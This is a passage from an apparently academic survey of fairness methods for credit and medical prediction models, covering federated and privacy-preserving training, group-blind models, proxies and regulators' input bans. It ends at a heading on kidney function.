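θ = Σ (n_c/n) θ_c

Suppose three banks estimate how strongly missed rent payments predict default. The first has 8,000 records and gets a coefficient of 1.0, the second has 1,500 and gets 1.2, and the third has 500 and gets 3.0. The average, weighted by number of records, is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.13. If only the third bank serves mainly group B, its records have little effect on the shared model. Further rounds of training do not fix this, because every round weights the banks in the same way.

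### One round of data collaboration analysis

Imakura and Sakurai (2019), in *Data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets*, proposed sharing compressed records instead of models:

1. The institutions agree on an anchor dataset of public or invented records, which all of them may see.
2. Each institution i chooses a private function f_i that turns a record into a shorter list of numbers. It applies the function to its own records and to the anchor records.
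3. It sends both compressed sets to a central server, along with the true outcomes of its own records. It keeps the function secret.
4. The server compares the compressed anchors and finds a matrix G_i for each institution, such that G_i f_i(x) ≈ G_j f_j(x) for any record x.
5. The server uses these matrices to put all the compressed records into a common form, then trains one model, h, on them.
6. Each institution receives h and its own matrix, and predicts a new person's outcome as h(G_i f_i(x)).

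Suppose a record contains only income a and debt b. Bank 1 compresses it to 2a + b, and bank 2 to 6a + 3b. An anchor record with a = 1 and b = 1 becomes 3 at bank 1 and 9 at bank 2, and one with a = 2 and b = 1 becomes 5 and 15. The server doesn't know either formula, but bank 2's anchor values are three times bank 1's, so the server divides bank 2's values by 3. If bank 2 had used a + 2b, its anchor values would have been 3 and 4, and no rescaling would have matched them exactly to 3 and 5.

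Federated averaging needs many exchanges, which is difficult for a hospital whose records are on a server without an outside connection. In *FedDCL* (Imakura and Sakurai, 2024), hospitals send compressed records to a regional server, and the regional servers carry out federated learning among themselves, so each hospital communicates only twice. In tests on six datasets, including credit ratings and intensive-care stays, this method predicted about as well as federated averaging and much better than a model trained at one institution. *FedDCL* leaves institutions with differing populations to future work and does not report results by group. Compression could harm a small group if it discards a variable that varies little overall but predicts that group's outcomes well.

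Both basic methods work without the sensitive attribute, but an institution needs it to check the finished model by group, and often nobody has it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed measuring and correcting unfairness without this attribute as a key problem for the field.

### A fairness penalty can follow the overall majority

One way to make a shared model fairer is to add a penalty during training that grows with the gap in approval rates. In the earlier example of a perfect model, reaching demographic parity with the fewest mistakes meant raising group B's approval rate from 60% to 75%, the repayment rate of the majority, group A, so all the mistakes fell on group B.

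Suppose one bank in the network has the opposite mix, with 80% of its applicants from group B. Under the shared model, its error is 0.8 × 15% = 12%. If it trained its own fair model, it would approve 60% of both groups and have an error of 0.2 × 15% = 3%.

*On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Suppose the majority group makes up ½ + δ of the data, and a model's departures from parity, summed over groups and predictions, are at most ε. If the variables and the group together determine the outcome, the most accurate such model approves every group at a rate within ε(1 + 1/(2δ)) of the majority's true rate. The result covers demographic parity and does not extend to equalized odds.

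They tested the effect by dividing census records among four imaginary institutions, called clients in federated learning. Women made up 80% of client 1's records and 20% of the others'. A second test used photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the sensitive attribute and sex as the outcome. The table gives accuracy for one of the two fair training methods they tried, with their remedy in the last row.

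| Training | Census, client 1 | Census, others | Photographs, client 1 | Photographs, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no fairness penalty | 82.5% | 90.3% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Alone, with penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% | 69.7% | 87.6% |
| Joint, with penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| Joint, SA-DRO | 79.3% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 88.1% |

With the penalty, client 1 lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy in both tests by joining the others, while the other clients gained more than 1 point. The second fair method gave similar results on the census records.

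The census figures are odd. Chen and colleagues found that women's incomes are easier to predict in these data, so a client with mostly women should have had the higher accuracy without a penalty. The paper may have swapped the sexes. If so, the comparison would still hold, because client 1's majority would still be a minority in the network.

### Reweighting the groups

SA-DRO, short for sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for a range of possible group shares instead of only the observed ones. With two groups, it looks for the model f that minimises:

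the largest value of q_A · err(A) + q_B · err(B) + λ · (parity penalty)

Here q_A and q_B are group weights that add up to one and may differ from the true shares by at most a set amount, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the total and shifting weight towards the group that contributes more to it. If the weights move from 80% and 20% to nearly equal, the majority loses most of its influence on the common approval rate.

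In the experiments, SA-DRO brought client 1 back to about the accuracy it had when training alone. The 0.3-point difference on the census records is too small to count as a gain, since client 1 had only 750 test records and its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the photographs, client 1 still did slightly better alone. SA-DRO therefore removed most of the harm from joining but gave client 1 little reason to join.

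It also changes who gets favourable decisions. Lei and colleagues trained a single model on census data that were 80% male. An ordinary neural network predicted a high income for 7.7% of women and 26.0% of men. These rates became 22.7% and 25.0% with the standard penalty, and 15.4% and 16.6% with SA-DRO. If a high predicted income led to a loan, women would get more loans under the standard penalty than under SA-DRO, although more of those approvals would be mistakes. A pull towards the majority can therefore raise the smaller group's chances of approval even though it makes predictions for that group less accurate.

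### Personalised fair models

The bank with 80% of its applicants from group B needs a different fair model from the other banks, even if identical applicants repay at the same rate everywhere. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, therefore let the clients share an accurate model and make it fair separately. Averaged over clients, their method minimises:

loss of the shared model + λ × [loss of the personal model + parity penalty + (γ/2) × distance²]

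The distance is between the parameters of the personal and shared models, so a larger γ keeps the two models closer together. In each round, a client calculates how to improve the shared model's accuracy, fits a fair personal model near it, and sends back an update based on both. The server averages the updates, weighting each client equally. Each client keeps its personal model at the end.

The researchers tested this with five simulated clients, one with a different majority group from the rest. The table gives that client's accuracy and parity gap.

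| Training | Census income, by sex | Reoffending, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, no fairness penalty | 85.1%, 18.8 points | 65.8%, 29.1 points |
| Alone, with penalty | 81.9%, 3.7 points | 63.0%, 4.5 points |
| One shared model, with penalty | 81.9%, 10.4 points | 63.8%, 15.5 points |
| pFedFair | 84.7%, 3.1 points | 65.4%, 5.1 points |

Here the shared fair model left the client with a much wider parity gap than the client had alone, though unlike in 2024 it did not reduce the client's accuracy. pFedFair kept the gap narrow and was nearly as accurate as joint training without a penalty. Every client in both datasets was more accurate with pFedFair than with a fair model of its own. The individual figures are imprecise, especially for reoffending, where the five clients had only 600 test records between them.

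Fairness at each client does not guarantee fairness across the network. Suppose two banks have 1,000 applicants each. The first has 800 from group B and approves 60% of both groups, and the second has 800 from group A and approves 75% of both. Neither bank has a parity gap, but across the two banks 72% of group A and 63% of group B get loans, a gap of 9 points.

### Adjusting the variables in private

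Institutions can also make their data fairer before joint training begins. Pessach, Tassa and Shmueli (2021), in *Fairness-Driven Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, do this by bringing the two groups' distributions of each numerical variable closer together. They divide each group's values into equal-sized bins, then move the advantaged group's values towards the range of the matching bin in the other group:

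new x = (1 − λ)x + λ[u + (x − v)/(v′ − v) × (u′ − u)]

Suppose a test-score bin runs from v = 1,150 to v′ = 1,250 in the advantaged group and from u = 1,050 to u′ = 1,150 in the other. A score of 1,200 is halfway up the advantaged group's bin, so a full adjustment (λ = 1) changes it to 1,100, which is halfway up the other group's bin.

The bin boundaries depend on every institution's records, so the institutions find them by secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to reveal the result of a calculation but not its inputs. To find a group's median score, for example, they start with a guess. Each institution counts how many of its scores for that group are lower, and the protocol reveals only whether the combined count is above or below half the group's size. They adjust the guess and repeat. The method assumes that all institutions follow the protocol and do not collude.

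The researchers tried the method on 6,167 records from a reoffending dataset, divided among three parties. They measured unfairness by adding the difference in false-positive rates between groups to the difference in false-negative rates. This measure fell from 0.29 to 0.08, while accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. Three bins worked about as well as ten. They then trained the final model on the combined records without privacy protection, so the experiment tested the adjustment and its running time but not private training as a whole.

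A model trained on adjusted scores should also receive adjusted scores for new applicants, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Regulation B forbids American lenders to adjust scores by race.

### Sending synthetic records

Wu and colleagues have each client send the server invented records in place of its real ones. The client first adjusts a set of invented records until a model trained on them predicts its real records well and has a small parity gap. It then feeds this set to a generator that adds random noise for privacy and produces a new set to send to the server. The server combines the sets from all clients and trains an ordinary model on them, with no further fairness step and no repeated exchanges.

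A test of the method used data on 20,798 law students, split between two clients, to predict who would pass the bar exam. Race was the sensitive attribute.

| Training data | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 88.5% | 43.8 points |
| First stage only, weak fairness penalty | 88.0% | 9.0 points |
| Both stages, no fairness penalty | 87.9% | 11.2 points |
| Both stages, weak fairness penalty | 87.9% | 9.2 points |
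| Both stages, best penalty for parity | 88.3% | 8.9 points |

The privacy stage accounts for most of the full method's improvement, since it narrowed the gap to 11.2 points without any fairness penalty. Stronger penalties did not consistently narrow the gap further, and two of those tested left it wider than 11.2 points. The fairness penalty works on its own, but the experiment gives little evidence that it adds much once the privacy stage has blurred the data. The researchers did not report error for each group, so it is unclear whether predictions became less accurate for one of them.

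The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The second stage limits how much any one input record can affect the output, but its input records are synthetic. A real student may have influenced many of them, so limiting the effect of each record does not automatically limit the student's effect to the same degree.

### Who has to know the sensitive attribute

| Method | What leaves the institution | Who needs the sensitive attribute |
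|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Model parameters and record counts | Nobody, except to check results by group |
| Data collaboration analysis | Compressed records and true outcomes | Nobody, except to check results by group |
| SA-DRO | Information for updating the shared model | Each institution, for its training records |
| pFedFair | Model updates | Each institution, for its training records |
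| Private adjustment of variables | Encrypted counts, then whatever joint training requires | Each institution, for its training records and, to treat new cases consistently, at prediction |
| Synthetic records | Invented records, including an invented sensitive attribute | Each institution for its training records, and whoever uses the model at prediction |

The four fairness methods therefore suit a hospital that records ethnicity or an American mortgage lender that records race. A card issuer that has no labels would need help from a third party that holds only the sensitive attribute. The mortgage lender still could not use Wu and colleagues' model, because it takes race as an input. SA-DRO and pFedFair can produce group-blind models, but it is unsettled whether a lender may use race in training.

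The experiments on these four methods used public datasets divided among simulated institutions. Real hospitals and banks also differ in how they record variables and define outcomes, but the tests did not include these differences.

### When an institution gains by joining

Even without a fairness penalty, an institution may predict better alone. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate when this happens for institutions that each want to estimate an average, or a linear relation, in their own population. For an average, let μ be the typical noise variance of one record and σ² the variance of the true averages across institutions. An institution with n records has an expected squared error of μ/n alone. If M institutions with n records each average their estimates, the error becomes:

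μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M

As with pooled records, more partners reduce the noise (the first term) but add bias (the second). Joining helps if n is below μ/σ² and does harm above that. For a repayment rate of about 60%, μ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the banks' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, σ² is 0.0025, so equal-sized banks gain by joining only if each has fewer than 96 records of the relevant kind.

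In the researchers' own examples, μ = 10 and σ² = 1, so the threshold is 10 records.

| Records held by a, b and c | Institution | Error if all work alone | Error if a and b join, c works alone | Error if all three join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | a and b | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| | c | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 25, 25, 25 | a and b | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| | c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | a and b | 2 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
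| | c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

When c has 25 records, more than a and b have combined, a and b do better without it because its records would dominate the average. Institution c would do best by joining with just one of them, which would lower its error to 0.39. But that partner's error would be 1.72, so the partner would leave c and join the other small institution. The only stable arrangement is for a and b to join together while c works alone.

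Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if each institution uses a personalised average, choosing the best weight for every other institution's estimate, each has its lowest error when all take part, because it can give an unhelpful partner a weight near zero. With three institutions of 30 records each and one of 300, joining together lowers each small institution's error from 0.333 to 0.269, and the large one's from 0.0333 to 0.0325. The large institution gains so little that even a modest burden from taking part could deter it.

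When one large institution leaves, others can follow. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* gives an example in which the institution with the most data gains nothing and drops out. The next largest could have gained only from that institution, so it leaves too, and eventually nobody collaborates. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) describes the opposite, where participation grows to a stable level once institutions expect enough others to join.

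These models treat each institution's records as fixed, but an institution may also choose how many to collect. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows how this can affect small groups, using an example of two hospitals. Each sees mostly one type of patient, and only 1% of its patients are of the other hospital's main type. If the hospitals share records, each needs to collect only a few, but if one contributes nothing, the other has to collect about 100 on average before it sees a patient of the rarer type. Such free-riding can make the total cost of data collection arbitrarily higher than under cooperation.

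Avrim Blum and co-authors have studied how to divide this work. Their 2017 paper, as Donahue and Kleinberg summarise it, describes a way to gather additional records from the participants in stages that gives all of them a reason to stay. Later work by Blum, Haghtalab, Phillips and Shao examines whether a division of the work is efficient and whether any participant would envy another's share. Participants could also be paid. In *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the proceeds so that the least satisfied subset of participants is as satisfied as possible. They tested the rule on detecting computer intrusions, not on loans or patients.

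An institution's reason to join may also conflict with the interests of a group it serves. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a bank's applicants and group B makes up the rest. If joining lowers A's error by 2 percentage points and raises B's by 5, the bank's average error still falls by 1.3 points, so the bank has a reason to join. Donahue and Kleinberg's model treats each institution's population as a single group, so it cannot represent this conflict.

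A server could try to protect such groups by giving more weight to institutions whose models treat groups more equally. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairis* that none of the averaging rules they tested was consistently best when institutions' data differed in ordinary ways. Dishonest participants can also skew fairness-aware averaging.

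## What is lost when a model cannot see the sensitive attribute

The fairness methods in the previous section all need group labels. Many lenders never have these labels, and others have them but are not allowed to use them in the finished model. How much they lose depends on which situation they are in and on how much the permitted variables reveal about the missing attribute.

### Fairness through unawareness

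The simplest approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the sensitive attribute and train the model on everything else. This guarantees that two people with identical remaining data get the same decision, whatever their groups, but approval rates and error rates can still differ between groups because the model can use proxies for the attribute.

Suppose 75% of a lender's 800 group A applicants repay and 60% of its 200 group B applicants do. The lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and all it knows about each applicant is whether they live in the east or west of the city.

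| | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80 | 160 | 65% |
| West | 720 | 40 | 74% |

If the lender used the group directly, it would approve all of group A and none of group B. Using only the address, it approves everyone in the west and nobody in the east, which is 90% of group A and 20% of group B. Deleting the label narrows the gap in approval rates from 100 points to 70, but the lender now refuses 80 members of group A because they live in the east.

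Real datasets often contain stronger proxies than this. Liang and colleagues cite a study that predicted people's gender almost perfectly from their purchases, and their race and political ideology fairly accurately. In *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) predicted sex correctly for about 88% of people in the census income data, using only the other variables. Leaving sex out of a simple linear model lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and narrowed the average gap between the sexes in true-positive and false-positive rates only from 13 points to 10. In records of reoffending, accuracy fell by the same amount and the gap did not change.

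A lender that never has data on people's groups cannot aim at any fairness goal. It cannot reliably remove proxies either, because identifying them requires that data. At some banks, a compliance team holds the sensitive data and gives the modelling team only variables that do not reveal it. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, calculated how much this would reduce accuracy once a classifier already met various fairness requirements. When the same alteration applied to everyone, altering the variables until they revealed almost nothing about the group lowered accuracy by a further 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on average. A small loss is plausible because, if a model already approves equal shares of both groups, a single variable recording its decisions would preserve all of its accuracy and reveal nothing about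 the group.

### Using the attribute only in training

A lender that knows the groups of its past applicants can use them to steer training towards a smaller gap, then give the finished model only permitted variables. Oneto and colleagues designed a method of this kind. They wanted the accuracy of a separate model for each group without having to know a new applicant's group. Their method uses multitask learning, which trains several related models together so that each can learn from the others' records:

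1. Train one shared model and a variant of it for each group, with a penalty on the distance between each variant and the shared model.
2. Require people with the same true outcome to receive the same average score in every group. This is an approximation to equalized odds that makes the calculation easier.
3. Train another model to guess a person's group from the permitted variables.
4. Train the variants again, using the guessed groups in place of the recorded ones.

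The first step minimises:

θ · loss(shared) + (1 − θ) · average loss(variants) + ρ[λ · size(shared)² + (1 − λ) · average distance²]

Here θ sets the weight on the shared model's accuracy, ρ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and λ divides the penalty between the size of the shared model's parameters and the variants' distance from that model. A large penalty on distance keeps all the variants close to the shared model, which protects a small group from a variant fitted to a handful of records. If the penalty is small, each group gets an almost separate model. For a new applicant, the trained system predicts the person's group and applies that group's variant.

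The table compares three versions with the fairness requirement. The groups are men and women. Accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies, and the gap is the average difference between them in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Model | Census income: accuracy, gap | Reoffending: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, without sex | 82.0%, 6 points | 75.7%, 3 points |
| Variant chosen by recorded sex | 88.3%, 3 points | 82.1%, 6 points |
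| Variant chosen by guessed sex | 87.6%, 1 point | 81.3%, 1 point |

Predictions were nearly as accurate with guessed sex as with known sex, and the gap became smaller. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to wrong guesses near the cut-off between favourable and unfavourable predictions. In the census data, the guesses were right for 87% of people overall but only 75% of those closest to the cut-off, so many people near it got a variant more or less at random.

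These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The system's decisions depend only on the permitted variables, so a sufficiently flexible group-blind model could make the same decisions without explicitly predicting sex. Some of the improvement over the shared linear model probably comes from that extra flexibility. The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. Without the fairness requirement, the variant for men misclassified only 7.2% of men, although Chen and colleagues estimated that the lowest achievable error for men in the census data was between 10% and 19%.

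The method also treats people according to the group they resemble. A woman whose file looks like a typical man's gets the men's variant, even if the women's variant would have predicted her outcome correctly.

### The hair-length example

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this is a general problem with using the attribute only in training. A model that has to reach demographic parity without seeing the group can do so by rewarding traits typical of the disadvantaged group, even when those traits are irrelevant to the decision.

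They illustrate this with invented hiring records. An employer has always hired on work experience alone. Men have 11 years of experience on average and women 5, so the employer has hired far more men. The records also include hair length. Women have longer hair on average, but hair length never affected hiring. An ordinary model learns to hire experienced people. It agrees with the employer's past decisions 96% of the time and hires women at 26% of the rate for men.

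The researchers then trained a model for parity, using sex in training but not as an input. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. The model had learned to score applicants higher for having long hair. In a simplified example that shows who gains and who loses, the ordinary model hires anyone with at least 10 years of experience, and the parity model hires anyone whose years of experience plus 0.4 times their hair length in centimetres is at least 13.

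| Candidate | Experience | Hair | Ordinary model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 11 years | 3 cm | Hired | 12.2, rejected |
| Woman | 6 years | 20 cm | Rejected | 14, hired |
| Man | 11 years | 3 cm | Hired | 12.2, rejected |
| Man | 6 years | 20 cm | Rejected | 14, hired |

The experienced woman with short hair loses her job offer under a rule meant to help women, and the inexperienced man with long hair gains one. An employer that could see each candidate's sex would not need to consider hair length. It could rank women and men separately by experience and set a lower threshold for women, so no woman would lose out to a less experienced woman.

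Lipton and colleagues prove that such group-specific thresholds give the most accurate model for any permitted gap in approval rates. A model that uses the attribute only in training can match that accuracy if the other variables fully reveal the group, but can never exceed it. This is because an employer who knows the group can still use any rule that ignores it.

Menon and Williamson's rule for the most accurate model with a given parity gap also rewards long hair, because its threshold rises with the probability that the applicant belongs to the favoured group. Suppose half the candidates are men, the ordinary threshold is a 50% chance of being a good hire, and λ is 0.5. A woman whose file makes her look 90% likely to be a man faces a threshold of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 70%. A man whose file makes him look 20% likely to be a man faces a threshold of 35%. Any variable that helps to tell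 men from women will shift these thresholds, even if it is irrelevant to the job.

If the employer does not collect hair length and experience is the only variable left, a group-blind employer can reach parity only by relying less on experience, which makes the decisions more random for everyone. Proxies are also often harder to recognise than hair length. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model that reached parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This would put a woman who applied to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

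Lazri and colleagues found a related kind of arbitrariness in the most accurate classifier that is equally accurate for both groups. It gave some people with very similar records sharply different chances of a favourable decision. Requiring similar scores for similar people can prevent this, but combining that rule with a group fairness requirement could lower accuracy considerably, particularly when the classifier could not use group membership.

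### Whether trained networks infer the group

The hair-length data are artificial, so they do not show how often real models behave this way. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in neural networks trained on photographs of celebrities in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). They chose nine traits, such as smiling or looking young, and paired each one as the prediction target with each of the others as the sensitive attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair they trained 12 networks with increasingly strong penalties for departing from demographic parity. None received the sensitive attribute as an input.

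They then tried to read the attribute from each network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, this became easier as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted attractiveness, the accuracy of reading sex from that layer rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. The networks were learning to separate the groups more clearly so that they could treat them differently.

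The researchers also built a network that did this openly. It had one output f(x) for the target and another, g(x), for the person's sex, and they combined them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Suppose g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = −0.1. If f(x) = −0.2, someone who looks like a woman scores 0.2 and gets a favourable decision, while someone who looks like a man scores −0.3 and does not. Merging the two outputs into one gives a network with the same structure as an ordinary one. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of networks trained with a parity penalty. Lohaus and colleagues could therefore identify people who would have received a favourable decision from the penalised network if they had looked like the other sex.

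They conclude that such networks probably break American law in many settings, because they treat people differently by group even without being given the group. For employment, they cite a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act that forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on job-related tests, even as a remedy for past inequality. They cite no court ruling that settles whether a threshold that depends on a guessed group counts as a different cut-off score. The experimental finding is strong for photographs, which reveal sex almost perfectly. It should be weaker for a credit file that gives the network little information from which to infer race.

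Their result and the hair-length example leave developers with an awkward choice. Group-specific thresholds are more accurate and easier to explain, but American law forbids them in credit and in many hiring decisions. The group-blind alternative may be lawful, but it approximates the forbidden rule and makes mistakes about people who are unlike most of their group.

### When a regulator can control only the inputs

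Regulators rarely build models. They restrict the models' inputs, and a lender interested only in accuracy then builds the most accurate model it can. Liang and colleagues ask which inputs such a regulator should ban. The regulator can remove an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee test scores in bands instead of exact scores. The regulator may care about accuracy, equal errors or any mixture of the two, as long as it prefers every change that counts as an improvement under the definition used for the fairness-accuracy frontier.

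Their first theorem is that banning group identity as an input makes every such regulator worse off if and only if the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model.

In the address-change example, a group-blind lender can reach an error of 20% for one income group only by accepting 80% for the other. If the lender knows the borrower's income group, it can use the right rule for each and reduce both errors to 20%. Compared with any group-blind outcome, this lowers the error for at least one group without raising it for the other, and it makes the two errors equal. A ban on using income group therefore leads to a worse result even for regulators with very different priorities.

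With group-skewed inputs, banning the sensitive attribute hurts only regulators with certain goals. In the 90/70 example, a regulator that wants the lowest average error, or the lowest worst-group error, loses nothing, because the same model is best for both groups. A regulator that requires equal errors has to accept a 50% error rate for each group, instead of the 30% possible when the model can see the attribute.

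The regulator can get a 30% error rate for both groups without telling the lender who belongs to which group. Before passing the data on, it can replace the signal with a coin toss for half of the Blue applicants. The signal is then right 70% of the time for everyone, and the lender's model is formally group-blind. But a Blue applicant and a Red applicant who started with the same signal no longer have the same chance of approval. Liang and colleagues ask how the law should view a procedure in which group membership is used to prepare the data but not by the model itself.

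The theorem assumes that regulators have this kind of fine control, and it can fail for a regulator that can only ban or allow use of the sensitive attribute. Suppose 80% of applicants are Red. The most accurate model for Red has errors of 20% for Red and 25% for Blue, and the most accurate model for Blue has errors of 30% for Red and 10% for Blue. These inputs are group-balanced. A lender that cannot see the group uses Red's model for everyone, which leaves a gap of 5 points. A lender that can see the group uses each group's best model, which cuts Blue's error to 10% and leaves Red's at 20%. The gap doubles to 10 points, so a regulator that cares only about the gap would prefer the ban. The regulator could close the gap entirely by telling the lender that a random two thirds of Blue applicants are Red, which would make both errors 20%. Real regulators are unlikely to misreport people's race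 on purpose, so the theorem is a limited guide to ordinary bans.

The second theorem concerns other inputs, such as test scores, when group identity is allowed. An input is decision-relevant for a group if it would change the best decision for at least some of its members. Banning an input makes every regulator worse off if and only if the input is decision-relevant for the group with the higher error. In the rare case where both groups have the same lowest error without the input, the ban makes every regulator worse off only if the input is decision-relevant for both.

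When group identity is available, the worse-off group keeps its lowest attainable error all along the frontier. A relevant new input lowers this minimum, and the regulator can blur the input for the other group if using it there would widen the gap. If the groups start with equal minimums and the input helps only one of them, it creates a gap, so a regulator that wants strict equality gains nothing.

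Liang and colleagues give an example in which a test predicts perfectly for one group and is right 60% of the time for a second group. Without the test, the error is 50% for both groups. If group identity is banned, any information from the test helps the first group more, so a regulator that cares most about equality bans the test too. If group identity is allowed, the regulator can reveal the full test result for the second group and a blurred version for the first, which gives both groups an error of 40%.

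They apply this to university admissions. The University of California, which state law barred from considering race, once used test scores partly to find promising applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who would otherwise have been ineligible. It later stopped considering the scores. In 2023, the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions nationwide. The theorem implies that the ruling gave more reason to drop test scores only to universities willing to accept less accurate decisions in return for more equal ones.

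Both theorems assume that the population is known exactly. A small lender with limited data might lose accuracy by including an input that is harmless in theory, as Rolf and colleagues' results for very small groups suggest.

### How the cost depends on the proxies

The 90/70 example can be extended to show what proxies are worth. Suppose the lender cannot see the group but has a proxy that identifies it correctly for a share q of each group, and is otherwise unrelated to the signal and to repayment. To equalise the errors, the lender follows the signal for applicants who look Red and relies on it less for those who look Blue. The lowest equal error it can reach is:

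| Proxy identifies the group correctly | Error for both groups | Extra error from not seeing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 31.2% | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 32.9% | 2.9 points |
| 70% | 35.5% | 5.5 points |
| 60% | 40.0% | 10 points |
| 50% (a pure guess) | 50.0% | 20 points |

With a good proxy for group, the lender loses little accuracy. The loss falls on Red applicants who look Blue, because they get the less accurate treatment meant for Blue applicants. If the proxy is less than about 67% accurate, the lender can equalise the errors this way only by going against the signal more often than following it for people who look Blue. A better proxy therefore reduces the loss from banning the use of group, but it also means that the ban changes less about how the lender treats people.

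### What limited data add

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study the same dependence when the lender has to learn everything from a sample. Their main case limits the gap in true-positive rates to α. The most accurate model within this limit approves an applicant if:

2η(x) − 1 > λφ(x)

Here η(x) is the applicant's chance of repaying, φ(x) measures how strongly an approval would push the gap and in which direction, and λ is the adjustment needed to meet the limit. For a group-aware model, φ is positive for one group and negative for the other, and λ is at most 1 in absolute value. A group-blind model has to infer the group from each applicant's file. When the files reveal little about it, φ is close to zero, and λ may have to be very large to change enough decisions. In the worst case, λ grows in proportion to 1/α.

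λ multiplies the lender's estimation mistakes. If the lender can measure the gap only to within 1 percentage point, the excess error (the error beyond that of the best model within the same limit) is at most about 1 point for a group-aware model. For a group-blind model, it could be about 10 points when α is 10 points, and 20 when α is 5, ignoring constants in the formula. Mistakes in inferring the group add another term, which λ also multiplies. Hou and Zhang prove that no method with the same fairness guarantee can avoid this pattern in every population. If the limit is tighter than the sampling error, the excess error will be large in some populations however the lender trains its model.

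They tested the theory on simulated data with five variables, using 1,000 records to train the model and another 1,000 to adjust it. The table gives the error of the best possible model and the average error of their trained models.

| Permitted gap | Best possible: aware, blind | Trained: aware, blind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5%, 21.7% | 17.0%, 25.3% |
| 14 points | 15.7%, 23.5% | 17.5%, 28.6% |
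| 8 points | 16.1%, 26.3% | 18.3%, 31.2% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raised the error of the trained group-blind model by 5.9 points and that of the group-aware model by 1.3. Of the group-blind increase, 4.6 points would have occurred even with unlimited data. The rest was excess error, which rose from 3.6 points to 4.9. These simulations therefore do not show the sharp growth in excess error that the theory allows in the worst case.

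Part of the excess error also arises because the method is designed to keep the gap within the limit in 95% of samples. One competing method had an error of only 27.8% at the 8-point limit, but its gap exceeded 15.7 points in 5% of runs, compared with 9.1 points for the new method.

### Census records and law students

On the census income data, Hou and Zhang lost almost no accuracy by hiding sex from the model. With a permitted gap of 4 points between men and women, the error was 15.1% either way. Sex can be predicted well from the other variables, so a group-blind model can adjust its decisions nearly as precisely as a group-aware one. The requirement was also mild, since Chen and colleagues' census model had a gap of only 6 points without any fairness requirement.

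Lazri and colleagues used each dataset to generate a million artificial records, sorted these into 256 kinds of person, and calculated the most accurate classifier under each fairness requirement. This estimates the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, without the additional error of training a model. With the attribute available, the classifier could usually meet a single requirement exactly with little loss of accuracy. Combining requirements reduced accuracy more, and hiding the attribute reduced it further. When the classifier had to equalise both the group errors and the false-positive rates exactly, hiding the attribute lowered accuracy by 3% on the census data and 10% on records of law students.

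The proxies were about equally strong in the two datasets, so their strength does not explain the difference between these two figures. The researchers' measure of how far the groups' variables differ implies that the best guess of a person's group would be right about 73% of the time in the census data and 74.5% in the law data, if both groups counted equally. Yet the loss was more than three times as large for law students, so it must also depend on how outcomes differ between groups and on the fairness requirement. Sorting people into 256 kinds also discards details that could help a classifier tell the groups apart, so the loss may be smaller in both datasets for a model that uses the full records.

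A lender cannot predict from the quality of its proxies alone how much it will lose by leaving out the sensitive attribute. It would have to calculate the frontier with and without the attribute on its own data, which requires group labels for at least a sample of its applicants.

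## What happened when race was left out of medical and lending models

American medicine has tested group-blind prediction on a large scale since 2021, when kidney specialists took race out of the standard formula for kidney function. Heart and lung specialists have made similar changes. In several of these cases, researchers could check each group's predictions against direct measurements or later illness. There is less evidence from lending because Regulation B already keeps race out of American credit models.

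The effect of removing race from a formula depends partly on how race changed the result. In the kidney and lung formulas, it made Black patients look healthier than other patients with the same test results, so removing it leads to more diagnoses among Black patients. In several cancer models, it made Black patients look more at risk, so removing it leads to less screening or follow-up for them.

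### Kidney function

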